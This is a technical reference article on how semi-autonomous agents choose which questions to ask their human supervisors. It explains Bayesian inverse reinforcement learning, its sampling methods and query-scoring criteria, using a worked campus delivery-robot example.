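# Active Querying of Human Supervisors by Semi-Autonomous Agents

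## What a semi-autonomous agent is and what it can ask

A semi-autonomous agent is a robot or program that acts alone when it is sure what its human operator wants and asks the operator when it is not. In *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems*, Basich, Svegliato and colleagues (2020) use the term a little more broadly, for any system that works by itself under some conditions and needs human help under others. They count the vast majority of autonomous systems under development as semi-autonomous. Their examples include a space rover that stops and waits for a new plan when a wheel meets unexpected resistance, and a car that asks its driver to take over when it can no longer detect the lane markings.

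Suppose a robot carries parcels across a university campus. Its operator supervises a dozen such robots and has other work, so she cannot watch this one all day. At a junction, the robot can follow a paved path round to its destination or take a quicker route straight across a lawn, but it does not know whether she minds wheels on the grass. It has to decide whether to ask her anything, since every message takes some of her attention, and if so, what to ask. It can ask about the lawn, about a crowded doorway that it will reach in ten minutes, or about one that it may never reach. Cohn, Durfee and Singh also separate these two decisions in *Comparing Action-Query Strategies in Semi-Autonomous Agents* (2011), and concentrate on which question to ask.

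### The decision process

Most of the research describes the agent's situation as a Markov decision process (MDP), which has five parts: a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a transition function $T$, a reward function $R$ and a discount factor $\gamma$. A state is a full description of the situation at one moment, including details such as where the robot stands, how late the parcel is and whether the grass is wet. $T(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. The process is called "Markov" because this probability depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. $R(s,a)$ is a number for how good the operator considers it to take action $a$ in state $s$. Some papers attach the reward to the state alone, or to the next state as well. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (Bıyık, 2022) lists all three conventions,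 and the choice makes little difference here. The discount factor lies between 0 and 1 and reduces the value of a reward with every step of delay.

A policy $\pi$ is a rule that assigns an action to every state. Its value in a state is the total discounted reward that the agent can expect if it starts there and follows the rule:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = E\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t} R(s_t,a_t) \;\middle|\; s_0 = s,\ \pi\right]$$

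The Q-value does the same for a single action. It is the expected total if the agent takes action $a$ now and follows the policy from then on:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, V^{\pi}(s')$$

An optimal policy, written $\pi^*$, has the highest possible value in every state, and $Q^*$ stands for its Q-values.

Suppose that the robot is at the junction, where it needs two moves to deliver across the lawn and four by the path. A delivery gives a reward of 10, and the discount factor is 0.9. If the operator does not care about the grass, the Q-value of the lawn is 0.9 × 10 = 9 and that of the path is 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29, so the robot should cut across. If she assigns a penalty of 4 to the first move onto the grass, the Q-value of the lawn drops to 5 and the path is better. The figures in this paragraph and the next are this reference's own.

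Policy loss, which some authors call regret, is the value that the operator loses when the agent follows its own policy $\pi$ and not the best one:

$$\text{policy loss} = V^{\pi^*}(s) - V^{\pi}(s)$$

Both values use the operator's true reward function, whatever the agent believes about it. The robot's loss is 2.29 if it crosses the lawn and the operator minds, and 1.71 if it keeps to the path and the operator does not mind. If the robot thinks the two cases equally likely, the lawn is worth 7 on average and the path 7.29, so without help it takes the path, with an expected loss of about 0.86. An answer about the grass can therefore be worth at most 0.86 to the robot on this delivery. Cohn and colleagues measure the loss against the operator's own policy rather than the best possible one, but the two measures agree if the operator acts optimally.

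The usual assumption is that the agent knows everything in the MDP, including the transition probabilities, except the reward function $R$, which represents what the operator values. In place of $R$ it holds a reward belief, a probability distribution over the reward functions that the operator might have. Lopes, Melo and Montesano (2009) explain in *Active Learning for Reward Estimation in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the agent can judge how well an answer fits a candidate reward function only by computing Q-values for that function, which requires the transition probabilities. The assumption is also fairly natural, because engineers can measure how a robot rolls on wet turf but can't learn from a bench test whether a particular operator minds the ruts.

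Still, this is a strong assumption for a machine that works outdoors. Basich and colleagues stress that deployed systems rely on approximate models of their surroundings that may not cover every situation. An inaccurate model could also lead the robot to misinterpret the operator's answers. If it mistakes a bog for firm lawn and the operator tells it to use the path, it will conclude that she wants to protect the grass.

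### Kinds of question

*Maximizing Expected Value of Information in Decision Problems*, a doctoral thesis (Cohn, 2016), defines a query as a finite set of possible responses, each with a probability under each way the world (or the operator's preferences) might be. Those probabilities determine everything the agent can learn from the query, so two questions with the same probabilities are equivalent to the agent, even if they are worded differently. The definition leaves out the operator's side of the exchange, where the kinds of question differ a great deal.

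An action query asks which action the operator would take in a given state, present or hypothetical: "You are at the junction, the parcel is ten minutes late and the grass is wet. Which way do you go?" Cohn and colleagues imagine the operator driving the robot by remote control, and they think the question quite natural for a person to answer. Cui and Niekum disagree in *Active Reward Learning from Critiques* (2018). They argue that people are not used to working out the best action for a single moment without its context, and that an operator may not understand what actions the robot has. For example, an operator who thinks in routes cannot say much about wheel speeds. The operator also has to understand the state that the agent is asking about. In Cohn and colleagues' driving simulation, a state was a list of 68 features, so they suggested that an agent could show a human operator a simulated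 video clip or an annotated picture. Their experiments used a computer policy in place of the operator and so did not test how natural people find such questions.

When the agent requests a full demonstration, it picks the starting point and the operator does the whole drive, as in "Start at the loading bay and take the parcel to the library." Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this suits tasks with frequent actions, such as driving, where a person can more easily drive for a while in a simulator than label many unrelated snapshots. In their tests, which used small grid worlds and simulated experts, one demonstration taught the agent more than one action answer did. But when the agent could collect as many separate action answers as a demonstration has steps (8.8 on average), the separate answers taught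 it more. The choice therefore depends largely on how much time and effort each takes the operator. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the agent also chooses the dynamics under which the expert demonstrates, which on the campus could mean icy paths instead of dry ones.

Demonstrations require the most manual skill from the operator, who must control the robot well. Bıyık doubts that people generally can, because remote control is awkward, robots have many joints to coordinate, and human attention and planning are limited.

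The agent can also ask about the reward directly: "If a delivery is worth 10, how bad is it to drive on the grass?" The operator needs no driving skill to answer, but she must put her preferences into numbers on the agent's scale. Cohn studied these questions alongside transition queries, which ask how likely an action is to lead to each next state, and called the assumption that a user could answer either kind perfectly "somewhat unrealistic." That seems too mild for reward questions, because few people could say whether a strip of flattened lawn is worth minus 4 or minus 6, and in the example above the difference between minus 1 and minus 2 is enough to change the best route.

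A comparison shows the operator two trajectories (sequences of states and the actions taken in them) and asks which she prefers: "Round by the path in four minutes, or over the lawn in two?" She only has to recognise what she likes. *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (2018) describes comparisons as much easier for users than demonstrations but far less informative, and proposes adding questions about features, the properties of a trajectory on which the reward depends. By this reference's own arithmetic, a choice between two options carries at most one bit, while an action query with four possible actions can carry two, and a demonstration can carry up to two at every step. Bıyık describes several richer variants, including a slider for how strongly the user prefers one trajectory, a choice among more than two, and a full ranking. Cui and Niekum note that the two trajectories may go wrong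 in different places. The operator then has to weigh a rut in the lawn against a near miss with a cyclist when she wants neither.

Cui and Niekum's alternative is the critique. The agent proposes one trajectory, and the operator cuts it into segments and marks each as good or bad. If the route follows the path, clips a corner of the lawn and ends at the right door, she would mark the corner as bad and the rest as good. A few cuts label every action, and she sees each action in its setting. She does not need to know how to drive the robot or be near it. Cui and Niekum have in mind a robot that contacts a remote call centre when it runs into an error. But they assume that the operator has instructions to mark optimal actions as good and all others as bad, so an acceptable but second-best turn ought to count as bad. To follow that rule, she must know what the best turn would have been, which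 is most of what she would need to know to answer an action query.

An agent can ask more than one kind of question. In a thesis on robot teaching, Callaghan (2024) investigated an agent that picks the most informative query from a set that includes demonstrations, corrections, comparisons and good-or-bad critiques.

### Near relatives

Active querying grew out of learning from demonstrations, where a person performs the task and the agent generalises from the record. In the ordinary, passive version, the agent learns from whatever demonstrations it is given. In 2009, Lopes and colleagues let the agent choose the states in which a person would show it what to do. One reason to do this is to save human time, which *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls scarce. Another, which Bajgar and colleagues point out, is that the demonstrations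 people happen to give may rarely include the risky situations in which good behaviour matters most. For example, a campus operator might drive the robot for a week without meeting an ambulance.

Basich and colleagues use levels of autonomy to distinguish a human who answers the agent's request from one who steps in unasked. Under verified autonomy, the agent must ask for approval before it attempts an action. Under supervised autonomy, it goes ahead while a person stands by to override it. The agent doesn't have to ask a question in that case, but someone has to be watching, and the campus operator is not.

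Chernova and Veloso (2009), in *Interactive Policy Learning through Confidence-Based Autonomy*, built a learner that paused to request a demonstration when it was unsure, and whose teacher could also correct any mistake she saw. By "demonstration" they mean a single action in the current state, so in the terms used here their agent makes action queries, but never about hypothetical states. It learns a direct mapping from states to actions, with no model of how the world works and no reward belief. In a simulated driving task, the learner needed fewer demonstrations when it chose the moments itself than when the teacher chose them, but the teacher's corrections were critical to how well it finally drove. Active querying in general has this limit because an agent asks where it is uncertain, and a learner that has generalised too far from its examples can be confident and wrong, so it makes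 the mistake without asking.

The last related field is active learning in the usual machine learning sense, where a program chooses which data points a person should label, usually to classify new ones more accurately. Cohn names two differences: a semi-autonomous agent may ask for things other than labels, and its questions are meant to improve its decisions, not to increase accuracy for its own sake. His example is a program that recommends housing in Boston. It may be very uncertain how its user feels about high altitudes, but altitude hardly matters when choosing among homes in Boston, so asking about it would waste her time. Methods that select questions by uncertainty alone can make this mistake, but they remain in use because uncertainty is often much easier to compute than the value of an answer. Similarly, the campus robot may be very uncertain whether its operator would let it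 drive along the jetty, but it has no reason to ask if no parcel ever goes there.

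## How an answer becomes evidence about the operator's reward

If the operator tells the campus robot to take the path at the junction, the robot knows what to do there. It also has to work out what her answer implies for the next lawn, which it has not asked about. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) introduced a method for this, which Lopes and colleagues and Cohn and colleagues each later applied to action queries. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and looks for good behaviour. The Bayesian version updates the whole reward belief instead of settling on a single reward function.

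### From prior to posterior

The agent starts with a prior, which is its belief about the reward before the first answer. Ramachandran and Amir discuss several. A uniform prior treats all rewards between a lower and an upper limit as equally likely. A Gaussian or Laplacian prior puts most of the probability near zero, which suits a problem where most states hardly matter. For a task with a goal, where a few states should have high rewards and the rest low ones, they suggest a beta distribution, which favours values near the two extremes. A prior can also correlate the rewards of neighbouring states, as theirs did for a set of adventure games. On the campus, a prior of this kind would let an answer about one corner of a lawn inform the agent's belief about the rest of it.

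Next, the agent needs an answer model, which gives the probability of each answer under each candidate reward function $r$:

$$P(a \mid r, s) = \frac{e^{\alpha Q^*(s,a,r)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\alpha Q^*(s,a',r)}}$$

Here $Q^*(s,a,r)$ is the optimal Q-value from the previous section, computed as if $r$ were the true reward function. The operator is more likely to name an action the better it is in the long run. The confidence parameter α sets how strongly she favours better actions. At α = 0 she answers at random, and when α is large she almost always names the best action.

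Ramachandran and Amir assume that the person is trying to maximise total reward, not just experimenting. They also assume that her way of choosing stays the same over time and does not depend on what she did before, which lets the agent multiply the probabilities of separate answers. An operator who gets tired during the afternoon, or changes her mind about the grass, violates the second assumption.

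Bayes' rule combines the prior and the answer model into the posterior, the belief after the answer:

$$P(r \mid a, s) = \frac{P(a \mid r, s)\, P(r)}{\sum_{r'} P(a \mid r', s)\, P(r')}$$

The posterior becomes the prior for the next question. Other kinds of feedback, including good and bad labels, need a different answer model but use the same rule. For example, *MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) updates one shared reward belief from demonstrations, comparisons, ratings and emergency stops, with a separate formula for each.

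### An update with two candidate rewards

Suppose that only two reward functions are possible and that the agent thinks them equally likely. Under $r_1$, going left has a Q-value of 1 and going right has a Q-value of 0. Under $r_2$ it is the reverse. The agent asks which way to go, and the operator says "left". (The numbers in this example are this reference's own arithmetic.)

With α = 1, she says "left" with probability $e/(e+1)$ = 0.731 under $r_1$ and 0.269 under $r_2$. The prior is even, so after she says "left", the posterior probability of $r_1$ is also 0.731. If she gives the same answer to a second question of the same kind, it rises to 0.881. With α = 5, a single "left" raises it to 0.993.

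Each "left" multiplies the odds of $r_1$ against $r_2$ by $e^{\alpha}$, and each "right" divides them by the same factor. One answer at α = 5 therefore changes the odds as much as five of the same answer at α = 1. If the agent sets α too high, it may stop asking after one careless reply.

In *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the agent has the wrong value of α. They simulated experts at four levels of reliability, from random to optimal, and trained a learner on each expert under each of the four assumed levels. With few demonstrations, the learner did best when it assumed the expert was less reliable than she was. Overall, slightly underestimating reliability did less harm than overestimating it. The experts were simulated and acted in gridworlds (small worlds made of square cells), but the result agrees with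 the advice of Cohn and colleagues to use a lower α when answers are noisy or when no candidate reward fits all of them.

Multiplying both reward functions by 5 leaves the best policy unchanged but makes every Q-value five times as large, so the Q-values in the example become 5 and 0. At α = 1, the answer "left" then raises the probability of $r_1$ to 0.993, as it did before with α = 5. The answer model depends only on the product of α and the Q-values, so the agent cannot tell from these answers whether the operator cares five times as much or is five times as reliable. Researchers usually avoid the problem by assuming that they know α, as *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* notes. The scale matters when the robot has to decide whether finding a better route is worth interrupting someone.

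### Why an action answer is indirect evidence

When the operator answers "path", she names an action, so the agent has to infer Q-values from the action and then rewards from the Q-values. A Q-value also includes the rewards expected after the move.

In the earlier delivery example, the lawn has a Q-value of 9 if the operator does not mind wheels on the grass and 5 if she does, while the path has a Q-value of 7.29 in both cases. With α = 1, she would answer "path" with probability 0.91 if she minds and 0.15 if she does not. If the robot starts with a belief of 0.5 that she minds, the answer "path" raises that belief to 0.86, and the answer "lawn" lowers it to 0.10. These figures, too, are this reference's own. Since the path's Q-value is the same in both cases, the robot learns from the answer "path" only because it knows the operator turned down the lawn.

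An answer may also have several explanations. If there might be a flower bed on the far side of the lawn, "path" could mean that she wants to protect the flowers, the grass or both. Ramachandran and Amir give a similar example with four states. The expert keeps returning to one state, and from there the process either stays there, with probability 0.4, or moves to one of two others, with probability 0.3 each. A high reward in any of these three states would explain why the expert keeps going back.

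Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024), in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found the same ambiguity in a nine-cell gridworld where the expert always headed for a corner that ended the task. The corner's true reward was 10, but after 50 demonstrated steps the posterior still included mildly negative values, because an expert might go there either to collect a reward or to escape from somewhere worse. The corner's reward could be negative only if the rewards of other cells were negative too, so the agent had learned a relationship between rewards that separate estimates for each cell could not express.

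### Rewards that no answer can tell apart

More questions would settle some of these cases, but not all. If a reward function gives the same reward in every state at every step, every policy yields the same total and is therefore optimal, so any behaviour is consistent with that function. An agent that only looked for reward functions under which the operator's actions are optimal could never rule it out.

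The answer model lets the operator's answers count as evidence against a constant reward. Under this model, if the reward is constant, all actions have equal Q-values and the operator answers at random. The probability that she gives the expected answer to ten different two-option questions is then about one in a thousand, by this report's calculation. If she does give those answers, the agent can prefer a reward function that predicts them.

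But other reward functions predict exactly the same answers, however many questions the agent asks. Let $\Phi$ be any function that assigns a number to each state, and change the reward to

$$r'(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

This change is called potential shaping. Suppose that $\Phi$ is 5 at the junction and 0 everywhere else, with a discount factor of 0.9. The robot now gets an extra 4.5 when it enters the junction and loses 5 when it leaves one step later. The discounted loss is also 4.5, so the two cancel. If the robot is already at the junction, the value of every option drops by 5. In general, every Q-value in a state $s$ drops by the same amount, $\Phi(s)$, and the probabilities in the answer model do not change.

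With unlimited answers and a known α, the agent could therefore learn the difference between any two Q-values in the same state, but not their overall level. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) proved a similar result for a closely related model of choice. Even if the agent knows the expert's whole policy, the transition probabilities and the discount factor, for any value function there is a reward function that fits both it and everything the agent knows.

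One way to narrow the range is to restrict the candidate rewards. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives a condition on the transition probabilities under which a reward that depends only on the state is determined up to an added constant. Roughly, the actions must lead to states different enough that any shaping beyond an added constant would make the reward depend on the action. The campus robot's problem is even easier, since it knows the reward for a delivery and is unsure only about the grass. The other way is to use data from experts with different discount factors or transition probabilities, which Cao and colleagues show can also determine the reward up to a constant.

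If two reward functions give every answer the same probability, no number of questions will change their relative odds, which stay where the designer's prior set them. This is harmless while the robot works in the same surroundings, because both reward functions lead to the same policies there. It can do harm when the surroundings change, because a reward function that the robot learned on dry paths may give the right behaviour there but the wrong behaviour on ice.

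*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that a learner cannot detect from demonstrations either reward shaping or changes to the reward in situations that the expert's policy never reaches. An agent that may ask about hypothetical states can use action queries to learn about those situations.

### Choosing a policy for an uncertain reward

The robot usually has to act before it is certain of the reward function. Ramachandran and Amir proved that, if only the reward is uncertain, the policy with the highest expected value under the robot's belief is the optimal policy for the mean reward function, the average of the candidates weighted by their probabilities. The robot can therefore plan for that one reward function instead of comparing every policy under every candidate, which would be impractical even in a small world.

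The proof depends on the fact that the value of a fixed policy is a weighted sum of rewards. Let $w_\pi(s,s')$ be the discounted number of times that the agent can expect to visit state $s'$ if it starts in $s$ and follows policy $\pi$. With a reward for each state, the value of the policy is

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \sum_{s'} w_\pi(s,s')\, r(s')$$

The weights depend on the policy and the transition probabilities, but not on the reward, so a policy's average value over all candidates is the same sum with the mean reward in place of $r(s')$. The agent can therefore find the policy with the highest average value by solving one ordinary MDP with the mean reward.

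In the delivery example, the best route for the mean penalty of 2 is the path, which the robot already chose when it thought the operator was equally likely to mind or not. The answer "lawn" would lower its belief that the operator minds below about 0.43 (again this reference's own arithmetic), the threshold below which the robot would switch to the lawn.

The result does not hold if the transition probabilities are uncertain too, because the weights then vary along with the rewards. Cohn and colleagues also warn that the agent may plug average parameters into a reward function only if that produces the average reward, as it does when the reward is a linear function of the parameters. Suppose the unknown parameter is the position of a flower bed, which is at either the north or the south end of the lawn. The average position is the middle, so a robot that used it would avoid the only strip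 that is sure to have no flowers.

A policy can also do well on average but badly in some cases. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning* points out that an agent in safety-critical work may instead need a policy that is very likely to be near-optimal. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues compared the two aims in 100 random gridworlds, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the optimal policy 100 under the true reward. Under their most accurate posterior, the policy optimized for the mean reward scored 112.1 on average and 59.9 in the worst tenth of cases. A policy optimized for its worst tenth scored 107.7 and 62.1. Caution lowered the average by 4.4 points and raised the worst-tenth score by 2.2. The scores have standard errors of 2 to 3 points, so the gain could be chance.

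### Computing the posterior

When the list of possible reward functions is short, the agent can do the update exactly. Cohn and colleagues solve the decision problem once for each candidate in advance and store the Q-values. After an answer, the agent multiplies each candidate's probability by the probability that it gave to that answer, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The stored values also tell the agent how likely each answer is before it asks:

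$$P(a \mid s) = \sum_{r} P(a \mid r, s)\, P(r)$$

One test used 2,500 candidate reward functions. But ten unknown features with five possible levels each would produce almost ten million candidates, and the operator's real reward function could still be missing from the list.

For rewards that can take any of a very large number of values, Ramachandran and Amir draw samples from the posterior. Their algorithm, PolicyWalk, is a Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) method. It takes a random walk through the space of reward functions and, in the long run, visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability. The steps are:

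1. Pick a random reward function and compute its optimal policy.
2. Propose a neighbouring reward function on a fine grid.
3. Check whether the current policy is still optimal for it. If another action is now better somewhere, compute a new optimal policy, starting from the old one.
4. Move to the proposed reward function if its posterior probability is higher. If it is lower, move with a probability equal to the ratio of the two, and otherwise stay.
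5. Repeat from step 2, and average the reward functions visited to estimate the mean reward.

Because step 4 uses only a ratio, the agent never has to add up probabilities over all possible reward functions. Step 3 takes the most computation because the agent has to solve a decision problem, or at least check an old solution, for every proposal. Starting from the old policy reduces this work, since a small change in the reward usually changes the policy only slightly, but the walk may still need many thousands of proposals.

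Ramachandran and Amir also proved that, with a uniform prior, the number of steps grows only with the square of the number of states. Their proof requires the largest possible reward to shrink as the number of states grows. They say this is no real restriction because the rewards can be rescaled afterwards. Rescaling leaves the best policy unchanged, but it does change the strength of the evidence. With α fixed, smaller rewards make every answer less informative, and if α were raised to compensate, the bound would no longer hold. The guarantee therefore covers cases where the answers change the belief only modestly.

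### Cheaper methods since 2024

Bajgar, Abate and colleagues avoid the planning problem by reversing the calculation. Their method, ValueWalk, proposes a set of Q-values and works out the reward function that would produce them:

$$r(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a) \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')$$

The method calculates rewards from Q-values, which takes one step, because going from rewards to Q-values would mean solving the whole decision problem. It then checks the Q-values against the answers and the rewards against the prior. The calculation also provides gradients, which let the sampler make long moves towards likely values instead of short random ones.

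They measured the seconds needed for each effective sample, a unit that allows for the fact that successive samples resemble each other:

| Method | 9 states | 36 states | 144 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| PolicyWalk with a gradient-based sampler | 0.80 | 4.18 | 18.44 |
| Original PolicyWalk | 0.86 | 9.00 | 246.43 |

At 144 states, ValueWalk was about 320 times as fast as the original PolicyWalk. Part of this speedup came from a better sampler, but ValueWalk was still 24 times as fast as a version of PolicyWalk with the same kind of sampler. It remained slow on larger problems, taking between 2 and 19 hours to train on three standard control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart.

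AVRIL, a 2021 method, took 1 to 5 minutes on those tasks. It uses variational inference, which fits a simple distribution to the posterior instead of sampling from it. But it learns only one estimate of the Q-values, with no measure of their uncertainty, and its belief about the reward is far too narrow. This is a serious fault in an agent that uses its uncertainty to decide what to ask. Bajgar and colleagues tried a variational method in their 2025 work on active querying, found its uncertainty estimates unreliable, and went back to sampling, which they reran from scratch after every new demonstration. MAVRL builds on AVRIL and also trains a single Q-value network, so it may have the same weakness.

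QVIRL, a 2026 method by Bajgar and colleagues, keeps the speed of variational inference but fits a distribution to the Q-values themselves, including how they vary together. In the 100 gridworlds, its 90% intervals contained the true reward in 90% of states, against 89% for ValueWalk and 52% for AVRIL. It also learned from the raw screen images of two Atari games, which no earlier Bayesian IRL method had managed. In a test where the learner chose the starting point of each of up to 30 demonstrations, QVIRL almost matched ValueWalk, while AVRIL stopped improving after 10. All the experts were simulated, and the learner was given their α.

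Another approach is to keep the planning step and use more processors. Katupilla and Lakshminath (2026) did this in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* for demonstrations from several people with different preferences, where the program must also work out which demonstrations belong together. Eight processors made the program 4.79 times as fast, but its score for grouping the demonstrations fell from 0.80 to 0.14, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. They blame the step that merges the processors' results, which often counted one group of people as several. For a robot with two operators, one of whom minds the grass, that kind of error would matter more than the time saved.

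## Ways to score a question before asking it

The campus robot can ask about any junction on its map, so it must estimate in advance which answer would help it most. Researchers have given such agents three aims: to reduce uncertainty about which action is best, to reduce uncertainty about the reward function, or to make better decisions. These aims often lead to the same question, but they can conflict.

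Suppose the robot will pass two junctions on its next delivery and can ask about only one of them. At junction A, it can go left or right around a fountain. It thinks the operator is equally likely to prefer either side, and the penalty for a mistake is 1. At junction B, the left route is a service road and the right route crosses the hospital forecourt. The robot puts the probability that she prefers left at 0.9, but the penalty for a mistake is 20. Her preferences at the two junctions are independent, and she always names the action she prefers. All figures for this example, here and later in the section, are this reference's own arithmetic.

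### Reducing uncertainty about the best action

The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy. If the possibilities have probabilities $p_1, p_2, \dots$, their entropy in bits is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Entropy is 0 when the agent is certain. With two options, it reaches its maximum of 1 bit when both are equally likely. The robot's uncertainty is 1 bit at A and 0.469 bits at B.

In Active Sampling (AS), the method of Lopes and colleagues, the agent asks about the state where it is most uncertain what the operator would do. They did not use the agent's belief about the reward directly because it covers whole reward functions and does not single out any state. An agent can also be very unsure of the reward and still know what to do, as in a state with only one available action.

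AS therefore converts the reward belief into a belief about behaviour. For each candidate reward function $r$, the agent works out $\pi_r(a \mid s)$, the probability that the operator takes action $a$ in state $s$. It divides the range from 0 to 1 into $K$ equal intervals $I_k$ and adds up the probability of the candidates that fall into each:

$$\mu_{sa}(k) = \sum_r P(r)\,\mathbf{1}\!\left[\pi_r(a \mid s) \in I_k\right]$$

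Here $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if not. The score of a state is the entropy of this distribution, averaged over the actions:

$$\bar H(s) = -\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_a \sum_k \mu_{sa}(k)\,\log \mu_{sa}(k)$$

At junction A, half of the belief gives "left" a probability of 1 and the other half gives it 0, so the score is 1 bit. At B, the split is 0.9 to 0.1 and the score is 0.469 bits, so the robot asks about the fountain.

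AS takes little computation, because the agent can reuse the policies it has already computed for the candidate rewards and does not need to consider possible answers. But Cohn and colleagues call it "only a proxy" for what the operator wants, since it leaves out how likely the agent is to reach a state and how large the penalty for a wrong action there would be. If the penalty for a mistake at B were 2,000 instead of 20, the robot would still ask about the fountain.

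*PAC Apprenticeship Learning* describes another weakness, when the agent knows which action is best but not by how much. In its example, one action earns 1 and the other earns either 5 or 7, so the second action is better either way. But the answer model gives that action a slightly different probability in each case. If the score treats those probabilities as different, it comes to 1 bit, which is more than the 0.86 bits for another state where the agent does not know which action is best.

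With α = 2, the two probabilities in that example are 0.9997 and 0.999994. Separating them would take about 3,000 intervals, but the paper's own experiments used ten. The objection does hold for smaller margins. If the better action leads by either 0.3 or 0.9, its probability is 0.65 or 0.86. Ten intervals are enough to separate these, so the score is 1 bit even though the agent has nothing to learn about what to do. (The interval count and the smaller margins are this reference's own arithmetic.) Cohn and colleagues' version of AS avoids the problem because it uses the optimal policy for each candidate, which takes the best action with probability 1 whatever the margin.

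### Reducing uncertainty about the reward

Information gain measures how much an answer would narrow the reward belief on average. For an action query in state $s$, it is

$$IG(s) = \sum_r P(r) \sum_a P(a \mid r,s)\,\log \frac{P(a \mid r,s)}{P(a \mid s)}$$

The fraction compares how likely an answer is under one candidate reward function with how likely it is on average over all of them. If every candidate gives the answer the same probability, the logarithm is zero and the agent learns nothing from hearing it. The same quantity can be written as a difference between two entropies:

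$$IG(s) = H\big(P(a \mid s)\big) - \sum_r P(r)\,H\big(P(a \mid r,s)\big)$$

$H(P(a \mid s))$ is the agent's total uncertainty about the answer. The sum subtracted from it is the uncertainty that would remain even if the agent knew the reward function, because the operator's choices are partly random. In the two-junction example her answers are never random, so the sum is zero. The information gain is 1 bit at A and 0.469 bits at B, so the robot again asks about A.

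Leaving out the subtraction can stop an agent from learning at all. A 2023 method by Kweon, Hwang and Park requests whole demonstrations and starts each one where the sum of $H(P(a \mid s))$ over the states it will probably visit is highest. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning* points out that this entropy stays high wherever several actions are equally good. If three actions are tied for best, the operator picks among them at random, and her choice has 1.58 bits of uncertainty however often the agent asks. A state where the agent does not know which of two actions is best has at most 1 bit, so the agent prefers to ask about the three-way tie, where it has nothing to learn.

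Bajgar and colleagues built a gridworld to show this. One corner is a "jail", a cell with a negative reward that the agent can enter but never leave. All five actions there have the same result, so the expert's choice among them is completely random and has the maximum entropy, 2.32 bits. A demonstration that starts in the jail stays there, so every step scores the maximum. An agent using Kweon and colleagues' method requested demonstrations from the jail every time and learned nothing about the rest of the grid.

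Information gain gives the jail a score of zero because the answer is equally random under every candidate reward function. AS also gives it zero, because every candidate gives each action a probability of 0.2. Terminal states, where the task has ended and actions have no effect, are similar traps for an agent that uses action entropy if it is allowed to ask about them.

Bajgar and colleagues also tried asking for demonstrations from the state with the most uncertain Q-values. In the same gridworld, this method kept returning to states whose uncertainty no demonstration could reduce, probably because demonstrated actions never reveal the overall level of the Q-values in a state.

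Even a correct calculation of information gain can favour an unhelpful question. Once the robot knows that it should avoid the lawn, it may still ask questions to learn exactly how much the operator minds. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning* recommends learning the exact reward when the reward itself is of interest, for example to researchers studying what motivates mice in a maze. This may also suit a robot that will later work elsewhere, where the exact penalty for driving on grass could decide the route.

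A whole demonstration has too many possible outcomes to list, so the agent estimates the information gain by sampling. It draws reward functions from its belief, simulates a demonstration for each, and averages the logarithm of the same kind of ratio. Bajgar and colleagues simulated more demonstrations from the starting points that looked most promising. This worked as well as simulating equally many from every starting point, with about half as many simulations.

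### Improving the agent's decisions

Cohn, Maxim and colleagues (2010), in *Selecting Operator Queries using Expected Myopic Gain*, score a question by how much better the agent would act after hearing the answer. Let $\psi$ be the agent's present belief and $\psi'$ its belief after answer $o$ to question $q$. Write $\pi_\psi$ for the policy with the highest expected value under $\psi$, and $s_c$ for the agent's current state. The gain from that answer is

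$$\text{Gain}(q,o) = E_{r \sim \psi'}\!\left[V_r^{\pi_{\psi'}}(s_c)\right] - E_{r \sim \psi'}\!\left[V_r^{\pi_{\psi}}(s_c)\right]$$

The agent does not know the answer yet, so it takes the average over all possible answers. This is the Expected Myopic Gain (EMG):

$$EMG(q) = \sum_o P(o \mid \psi, q)\,\text{Gain}(q,o)$$

At junction B, the robot plans to turn left. The operator says "left" with probability 0.9, in which case the answer changes nothing and the gain is 0. She says "right" with probability 0.1, in which case the robot avoids a loss of 20. The EMG of asking is therefore 0.1 × 20 = 2. At A, either turn is wrong half the time and the EMG is only 0.5, so a robot that uses EMG asks about B.

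Because EMG measures value from the robot's current state, it also depends on how likely the robot is to reach B. If the robot reaches B on only one delivery in five, the value of asking about B falls to 0.4 and the robot asks about A. The two questions have equal value when the robot reaches B on one delivery in four.

A question that cannot change the agent's policy has an EMG of zero, no matter how uncertain the agent is. Cohn and colleagues give the example of a state where every action leads to the same next state. Chernova and Veloso's learner, which has no model of what its actions do, might ask for help there because it is unsure which action to copy.

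The earlier delivery example shows why both terms in the gain use the updated belief. Suppose the robot is 90% sure that the operator does not mind wheels on the grass. The lawn is then worth 8.6 on average and the path 7.29, so the robot plans to cross the lawn. If she tells it that she does mind, it learns that the lawn was worth only 5 all along, and it gains 2.29 by switching to the path. Comparing the path's 7.29 with the 8.6 the robot had expected would instead give a loss of 1.31, even though her answer did not make the delivery any worse.

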